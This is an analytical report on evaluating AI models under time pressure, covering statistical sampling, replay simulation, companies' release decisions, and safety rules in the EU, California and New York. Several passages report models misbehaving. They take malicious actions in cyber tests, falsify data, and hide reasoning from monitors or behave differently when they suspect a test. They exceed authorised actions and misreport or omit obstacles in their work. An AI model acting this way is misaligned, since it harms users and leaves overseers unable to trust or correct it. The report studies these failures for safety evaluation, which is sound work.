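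The wording of a test can matter as much as its subject. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester with time for only 50 runs of the stricter version would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no malicious actions.

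### Using fewer questions

An operator short on time may want to run only part of its usual test suite. If a model answers 80% of a large benchmark correctly, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions will usually be within 8 percentage points of that, and its score on 1,000 will usually be within 2.5.

Choosing questions carefully makes a short evaluation more accurate. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. About 100 questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with some 14,000 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points.

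A small subset of questions chosen to predict the total score works well for ranking models, but less well for checking an urgent fix. An error of two points is large compared with the regressions an operator is looking for. The selection also depends on the same questions being hard for new models as for old ones, and an update with an unusual side effect breaks that pattern. The subset may then leave out the only questions that would have exposed the fault. An operator with a few hours would do better to keep all the tests closest to the change and shorten the rest.

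Reusing old tests on an updated model is also difficult. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied a toxicity detector built on a changing commercial model. They argued that regression testing has to work differently for language models than for ordinary software, partly because answers vary from run to run and a prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. An operator therefore has to track failure rates across many runs rather than look for a single broken test.

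### What more computing power can speed up

More computing power shortens any test that software can both run and grade. If each answer takes 20 seconds and an operator runs 100 at a time, 2,300 prompts take less than eight minutes. An expert who spent three minutes reviewing each answer would need 115 hours.

Regression suites, such as the old jailbreaks that OpenAI reran on GPT-6 Astra, benefit most. Such a suite can overstate the robustness of a model that has trained on similar attacks, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model whose output it had not used in training.

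Automated red teaming goes further, because the attacking model reads each answer and changes its approach. OpenAI gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails. An operator can run thousands of these tests overnight, but they mostly find the kinds of harm the attacker was told to look for.

Replaying past traffic, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, needs no such instructions. An operator can also use it to test a new system prompt by putting the prompt in front of old conversations and comparing the replies. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. The fault was fairly common, so this one case is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer ones.

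Expert judgement is much harder to speed up. Hiring more clinicians takes time, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress often disagreed, so one hurried opinion is weak evidence. An automated grader can apply the experts' standards, but only after the experts have agreed on them and someone has checked that the grader applies them correctly.

A short evaluation can only partly test how a model behaves in long conversations. OpenAI has simulated people hold extended conversations with a model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grades every reply. This fits hours of talk into minutes, but the simulated people are deliberately difficult, and real people might not react as they do. Replay avoids inventing a person, but it replaces only the model's last reply, so evaluators cannot see where the conversation would have gone next. Williams and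 colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they tried simulating several turns, but their graders looked for faults in single replies rather than a slow drift into dependence or delusion.

A short evaluation cannot detect effects that take weeks to appear. For example, an overnight evaluation cannot measure whether people will rely on a chatbot more after a month of using it, no matter how much computing power is available.

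Rushing can also lead to mistakes in the tests themselves. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations nineteen days after publishing the model's system card, because it had configured the evaluations wrongly. An operator that releases a model an hour after reading its results is unlikely to notice such an error.

### How well replay forecasts real behaviour

The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the best public check on replay. OpenAI's researchers registered them on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Most of the published results use the later predictions.

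The forecasting results are mixed. A simple forecast assumes that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Williams and colleagues came closer than this for 11 of 20 behaviours but were no better overall. They did better where behaviour had changed, coming closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator most needs to know about these cases but cannot identify them in advance. The March predictions, the only ones completed before release, did not clearly beat either the no-change forecast or one based on challenging prompts.

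The simulation predicted far too few cases of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. That is about 21 times as high, a much larger error than the rough factor of ten in OpenAI's summary of the work. An operator that released the model based on this prediction would have badly underestimated how common the fault was.

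The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But engineers have to fix it before the emergency and test it on a model whose real behaviour they already know.

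Even a perfect simulation can miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that gives 100 million answers a day, such behaviour could still occur almost 500 times daily. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million conversations.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

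OpenAI also used replay to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on work that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Both models completed the last turn of 54,218 past tasks. Another model imitated the software tools' responses, so neither tested model could damage a live system. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

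Astra received 34 serious (level 3) flags, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. If the models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. At these rates, an operator testing each model on separate tasks would need about 30,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 tasks per model, the operator would expect only about two serious flags across both models.

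Some of the apparent improvement may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, also became more frequent even though the total fell.

Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the suspicions the models wrote down do not explain all of the difference, but it does not rule out an effect from unwritten ones.

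OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of this forecast with Astra's later behaviour. It cautions that tasks from its own staff do not directly measure safety among outside customers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, which is a strong argument for using replay to test models in ordinary chat.

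Models do not always disclose that they recognize an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading the model's reasoning may also become a weaker safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

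Apollo Research had three days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would cause. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate for that task and prompt. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this suspicion and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More runs would have lowered the statistical limit but would not have resolved the problem of Astra suspecting a test.

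Evaluators often don't know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

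A failed test deserves more weight than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real people's software during a security evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An operator in a hurry should therefore not dismiss an alarming result because the model seemed to know it was a test.

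### One right answer may not be repeatable

Most quick tests include only one try per question, which hides inconsistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants, and tried them repeatedly on 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when success had to be consistent across repeated tries and variants.

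The prompts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because each group began with a question that at least one recent model had already got wrong. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, which many urgent fixes do not affect. Still, a short evaluation can easily miss an occasional fault. If a model fails a particular prompt 3% of the time, one try will miss the fault 97% of the time, and four tries will miss it 89% of the time.

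An operator that can collect only a fixed number of answers must test fewer prompts if it repeats them. With 1,200 answers, it might ask 1,200 questions once or 300 questions four times. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of the average failure rate. Repeating questions is better for a small set of requests that the model must never get wrong, such as a request from a user who describes a suicide plan.

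Repeating a test also matters because attackers can retry. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan tested repeated attacks by hiding malicious instructions in material that GPT-6 Astra had to read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing only one attempt would have made both models look safer.

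## Whether a gate holds against rivals and deadlines

A test that reveals a regression protects users only if someone acts on the result. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers heard testers' doubts about a flattering version of GPT-4o and released it anyway. In the autumn of 2026, the company considered three more releases of models that had got worse in some way. It cancelled one and went ahead with the other two.

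### Three decisions in one autumn

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The model was supposed to be much better at doing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

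Those two faults are worse together. If someone asks an agent to tidy one folder and it also deletes files from another, an honest report at least lets the user restore them from a backup. If the agent reports that it only moved a few documents, the user may not notice the loss until the backup has expired. This problem is more serious when agents work more independently, because people check each step less often.

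Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) mostly welcomed the cancellation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Outsiders did not know how bad the results had to be for OpenAI to stop the release.

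Just over a week later, on 7 October, OpenAI published a safety report on an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had launched in late September. It released the update despite statistically significant declines on tests of how the models respond to users under 18. A month earlier, OpenAI had listed more consistent boundaries for users under 18 among the improvements in GPT-6 Astra.

A decline as small as 97% to 96.3% would be statistically significant if OpenAI tested each version on 10,000 prompts. Small changes between versions are also common. In OpenAI's August 2026 report on GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959 for handling requests about violent crime, compared with 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The score for nonviolent crime rose from 0.987 to 0.997. An operator would need about 8,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as small as the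 one for violent crime. A company that blocked every release with a decline of this size would release very little.

OpenAI explained the October results partly by saying that the tests left out an extra classifier. This is a reasonable point, since users interact with the whole system rather than the model alone, but how much it helps depends on whether the classifier was already protecting users of the old version. Suppose the old model gives teenagers a bad answer 3% of the time and the new one 5%, and the classifier stops 80% of bad answers from either. Teenagers would then get bad answers 0.6% of the time with the old version and 1% with the new one.

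| Bad answers that reach users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier on either version | 3% | 5% |
| Classifier on both versions | 0.6% | 1% |
| Classifier added with the update | 3% | 1% |

If the classifier was already running, it makes both versions safer but leaves the new one with two-thirds more bad answers than the old. If OpenAI introduced it with the update, teenagers could be better protected than before even though the model itself got worse. Running both complete systems on the same prompts would show which is true. The test without the classifier is still worth keeping, because SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed how a classifier can hide a regression in the underlying model.

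GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, in two versions called Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report for the release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. During testing, OpenAI saw that both models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before release. A refusal boundary is the level of danger at which a model refuses a request. A more cautious boundary makes a successful attack less likely, but it can also make the model refuse more people with good reasons to ask, such as biologists or security engineers. Mowshowitz considers the regression only partly mitigated, and praises OpenAI for reporting it plainly.

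OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, a coding agent might say it had finished a repair without mentioning that it could not run the tests. OpenAI's October report and its GPT-6.2 report both have a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company was probably already watching for this kind of fault. It released the models with the regression and disclosed it.

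### What distinguished the cases

OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released the others partly because GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were more serious. Both it and GPT-6.2 failed to be honest about their own work. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, and GPT-6.2 more often left out what had gone wrong. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra had also become worse at respecting limits on its actions. An unauthorised action can do damage that an omission from a report does not.

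Another difference is whether OpenAI could reduce the harm without retraining the model. A classifier can screen answers to teenagers, and a stricter refusal boundary can make up for some of the lost resistance to jailbreaks. An agent that misreports its actions is harder to filter, because the filter needs its own reliable record of what the agent did. OpenAI has part of that record because it monitors the use of external tools, but monitoring usually detects an action after the agent has taken it.

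Barez said that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. For GPT-6.2, that would mean trying jailbreaks that OpenAI had not used when it adjusted the boundaries. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, so a score equal to GPT-6 Astra's is weaker evidence than it would have been before.

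A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI had little to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had a good fallback in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and it kept releasing related models. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a report on GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October and names GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. OpenAI therefore lost one launch and perhaps six weeks at the frontier, a much smaller setback than shelving its only new model for half a year.

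This explanation doesn't fit the October update well, because the fallback was just as good. OpenAI could have kept the September versions of Sol and Luna while it worked on the results for users under 18. It apparently judged the decline in those results too small, or too well covered by other safeguards, to outweigh whatever the update improved.

OpenAI's published rule allows all three decisions. In its March 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI wrote that it used one set of tests mainly to look for regressions. If it saw "more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories", it would investigate further and assess the model more cautiously. The rule does not specify how large a decline must be, which categories matter most, or whether the release stops during the investigation. Some judgement is unavoidable, because a rigid limit on dozens of noisy tests would block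 harmless models. But without a limit set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a company applied the same standard when cancelling a release was expensive as when it was not.

The public learns about a cancelled model only if the company or its staff talk about it, and a cancellation for safety makes a company look responsible. OpenAI may have dropped other models for similar reasons without disclosing it, or released others after an argument that stayed private. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a planned flagship, which nobody could have said with confidence in 2025, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often they do.

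### The argument that a rival will release anyway

People who want to release a model despite a bad test result often appeal to competition. The argument has four premises:

1. A rival will soon release a comparable model, whatever this company does.
2. The rival's model will do about as much harm, so waiting will not make the public safer.
3. Waiting will cost the company customers, money, staff and influence.
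4. The company would use that influence to make AI safer than its rivals would.

If all four are true, waiting does not reduce risk and weakens a relatively careful company. Someone who cares only about safety could accept this conclusion.

The argument is most persuasive for dangers where an attacker can choose among models. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If a rival already offers one without safeguards, a company that holds back an equally capable model may change little. The same is true of models that can find flaws in other people's software. There, a careful company might even do some good by quickly giving defenders a strong tool.

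Most regressions in ordinary products are different, because each company's users are harmed by the model they use. A rival's flattering chatbot doesn't affect ChatGPT's users unless they switch to it. Suppose a company's new model would give 1,000 seriously harmful answers a day, while its old one gives 600. If the company waits two weeks for a repair, some users will leave for a rival. The second column shows how many harmful answers the rival's model would give if it served all the company's users.

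| Users who leave during the delay | Rival's harmful answers per day | Total per day if the company waits | Total per day if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 600 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 800 | 660 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1,200 | 780 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,080 | 1,000 |

With these invented numbers, waiting does more harm than releasing only if the rival's model is worse than the faulty one and more than two-thirds of users switch to it within the two weeks. Few services lose customers that fast. The table leaves out the new model's benefits, so it is least reliable for an emergency update that repairs a serious fault in the old model. But the case for speed then rests on the harm the old model is doing, and the rival is irrelevant.

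The first premise is often true in the long run. Several companies can build models of similar ability, and none can stop the others. But they time their releases partly in response to one another. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. If each company hurries because it expects the others to, the premise is true only because they all believe it.

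A simple game shows when that belief can change. Two companies each choose to wait for full testing or to rush. Each gets a payoff of 8 if both wait and 5 if both rush, and a company that waits alone gets 2. If a company that rushes alone gets 9, rushing is better whatever the other does, and a promise to wait is worthless unless someone enforces it. If it gets only 6, perhaps because a faulty release would damage its reputation, each company prefers to wait as long as it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. In this second case, a public cancellation like OpenAI's could help by making rivals more confident that they would not be waiting alone.

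Nobody knows which version of the game is closer to reality, and it probably varies between releases. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by Science Media Centre, wants clear rules led by governments rather than AI companies. Rules that bind every developer would help in either version, since a company would no longer have to guess what its rivals will do.

The third premise is weaker for a short delay than for a long one. A company that delays a launch by two weeks to repair a model loses some sales, and eight such delays in a year add up to 16 weeks. But the company can keep training its next model during the repairs, so a late release need not delay its research. The delay still matters if the company needs the revenue to pay for computing power, or if customers sign long contracts with whichever company is ahead that month.

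The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Every leading developer can sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, but they cannot all be right. A company also benefits from accepting the argument, much as the traders at JPMorgan benefited from a lower risk figure. The argument has no natural stopping point either. If avoiding a loss of influence justifies releasing a model with a small regression today, it justifies a slightly larger one next month. The company may then reach a decisive moment with a great deal of influence but no habit of using it to slow down.

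A defender can fairly reply that a company that always yields to rivals will have no influence, leaving the least careful developer to set the standard. This is a serious reason for a careful company to avoid long pauses that nobody else joins, but a much weaker reason to release a model with a fault the company has already found and could fix in a few weeks.

### What company policies say about rivals

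Several developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm, allows OpenAI to lower its own required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

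The clause is narrower than some have described it. It lets OpenAI adjust safeguards but does not excuse it from testing, and it covers only the framework's categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It does not cover a model that flatters people, misreports its work or gives bad answers to teenagers, so OpenAI could not have cited it to justify releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and did not need it to release the October update.

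The last condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop 60%. The first company could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company using the same clause could then drop to 61%. Both would still be more protective than the rival, but their safeguards would have fallen most of the way to its level. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the company's own estimate of that risk.

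The same revision removed persuasion from the categories that the framework required OpenAI to assess before release. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model is in use. Both views are compatible with GPT-4o's flattery later that month, which became obvious only once people were using the model.

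Other companies have also said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

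Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to pause alone. It separated the measures the company would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

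This applies the race argument to long pauses and catastrophic dangers, where it is strongest. Anthropic also kept a narrower promise to delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so a company in second place could read the policy as giving it no reason to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

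The revision shows that competition can alter a safety commitment years after a company makes it, even when the company is open about the reason. It is weak evidence about ordinary product releases, though. It contained no instruction to ignore a regression in Claude Code, and two months later Anthropic promised more testing for changes that might make the model less capable.

### How much time testers have had

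Policies and cancellations show what happens after a test, but competition can also reduce the time available for testing. Most of the evidence for this comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and OpenAI disputes parts of it.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that they had finished the tests, but that this was not the best way to work.

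That September, The Wall Street Journal added that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. However, OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated the model's written persuasion as just inside the "medium" band, and the company's policy at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. More time would probably have changed the rating without stopping the launch. But OpenAI learned that the model had crossed the medium threshold only after millions of people were using it, and crossing the next threshold would have blocked the release.

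The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months in 2022 and 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

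That answer is partly convincing, since automated tests need far less time than expert review, but it does not account for a danger that took an expert two months to find. METR wrote in its report on o3 that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and expected the model could do better with more effort to draw out its abilities, which gives some support to the concern that short evaluations miss things.

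The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on a near-final version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical. But a little extra training can alter a model considerably, so the company would need to test the final version to know that, though repeating a short list of tests might be enough.

Google drew similar criticism in spring 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report. The company said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. As with OpenAI's late reports that year, the delay does not show that the tests were late.

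The clearest link between a rival and a release date is from December 2025. Google had launched Gemini 3 in November to strong reviews. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo that told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. The newspaper also reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to make better use of signals from users, the kind of training data that had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery of users.

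Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the extra resources had helped, but that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and the code red was not the reason it was coming out that week. OpenAI published a safety report with the model. The employees' reported objection was about quality, and nobody has shown that the company dropped a safety test. The episode is therefore good evidence that competition affected OpenAI's priorities, but rather weak evidence that it weakened a gate.

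In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a safety report that covered it. The report on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered a related model that uses less computing power on each answer. OpenAI had done the same with o3-pro in June 2025, when it referred readers to the o3 report because both used the same underlying model. A shared model is a weaker reason to skip tests of dangerous capabilities than to skip a test of how politely the Pro version refuses, because the extra computing power is meant to solve harder problems. In August 2025, OpenAI chose to run its biological evaluations on the Pro version of GPT-5. It may have done so again for GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results, so the lack of a report doesn't show that it skipped the tests.

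Axios has since reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own policy. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that threshold. The company delayed its most important product of the year even though rivals were close behind, which suggests that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety testing. Even so, Apollo Research had access to the model for only three days.

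## Minimum checks proposed for rapid releases

Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests of severe risks. An operator with a failing model cannot wait four weeks for every fix, so regulators and developers have to decide which updates need that much testing and what checks the others need instead.

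### The EU code of practice

The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

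Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full risk assessment and explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, why the risks are acceptable. It must repeat the process if it has reason to think something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can undermine it if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, but it can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

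The code requires the full process for any material change, even an urgent fix, but no new assessment for immaterial changes. It gives examples of material changes but no measurable limit. In an emergency, the developer therefore makes the first judgement itself, when it has a strong reason to call the change immaterial.

The developer's report has to include the system prompt, but editing the prompt requires a new assessment only if the edit weakens the case for safety. OpenAI's Sunday-night instruction to avoid flattery would probably not have required one. It is less clear whether the flattering update would have. Flattery is not one of the four dangers, but developers must also draw on a longer list of possible risks, which includes risks to public mental health.

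The code does not allow developers to delay the tests, but it does allow them to send the AI Office their updated report up to 15 business days late. To qualify, a developer must immediately provide an interim report justifying the release, and the Office must consider the developer to be acting in good faith.

A developer can also do less if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It must show three things:

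- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new version to cause the harm in question.
- The new version scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer then does not need outside evaluators or a public summary of its report. This suits a narrow repair, but a developer applying these conditions is more likely to detect new abilities than changes in behavior. A retrained model might be no more capable in biology than before and still refuse fewer dangerous requests. The third condition covers such a change only if the developer knows about it, and research on fine-tuning suggests that developers often won't know without testing.

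The code allows a developer to switch off a dangerous feature at once and assess the repaired version afterwards, because a developer must restrict, withdraw or recall a model in use as necessary if its risks become unacceptable. Signatories also run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose. A developer could make every prompt edit a trigger point, but the code does not require this.

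Twenty business days is an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed minimum. SecureBio's check of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 business days from first access to final report, so 20 is realistic for a major release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices".

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

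Two US states rely mostly on disclosure instead. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

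Under both laws, a developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders were involved. Neither law exempts emergency fixes or imposes a waiting period, so a developer could publish the report and the fix at the same time.

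The laws do not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. A developer could set a sensible test, such as any retraining that changes the model's refusal rate on dangerous requests by more than one percentage point. But it could also set a test that almost no update would meet. In New York, a new office can make rules and might settle the question.

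A large developer must also comply with its own framework, and the laws forbid materially false statements about its compliance. A promise to retest every retrained model therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This is useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Most faults in consumer products would fall outside these laws. Under them, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that flatters millions of people or misreports its work does not easily meet that definition.

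If a critical safety incident occurs, the developer may have to report it while still fixing it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

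### Company policies and the White House accord

Developers' own policies have tended to call for retesting when a model becomes more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable, and deployment changes that make OpenAI's earlier reports on the model inapplicable. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which it has since replaced, called for reassessing a model that had become notably more capable or had accumulated six months of further training. These triggers are reasonable for catching new dangers, but an emergency fix is more likely to damage a model's behaviour than to make it much more capable.

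After problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations of every change to that product's system prompt. That promise is the closest to a rule for urgent fixes. Anthropic has also proposed that developers update their system cards when they substantially modify a model, which leaves open the same question as the state laws.

The White House accord is newer and less specific. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the government and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

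By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the date carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews follow in January.

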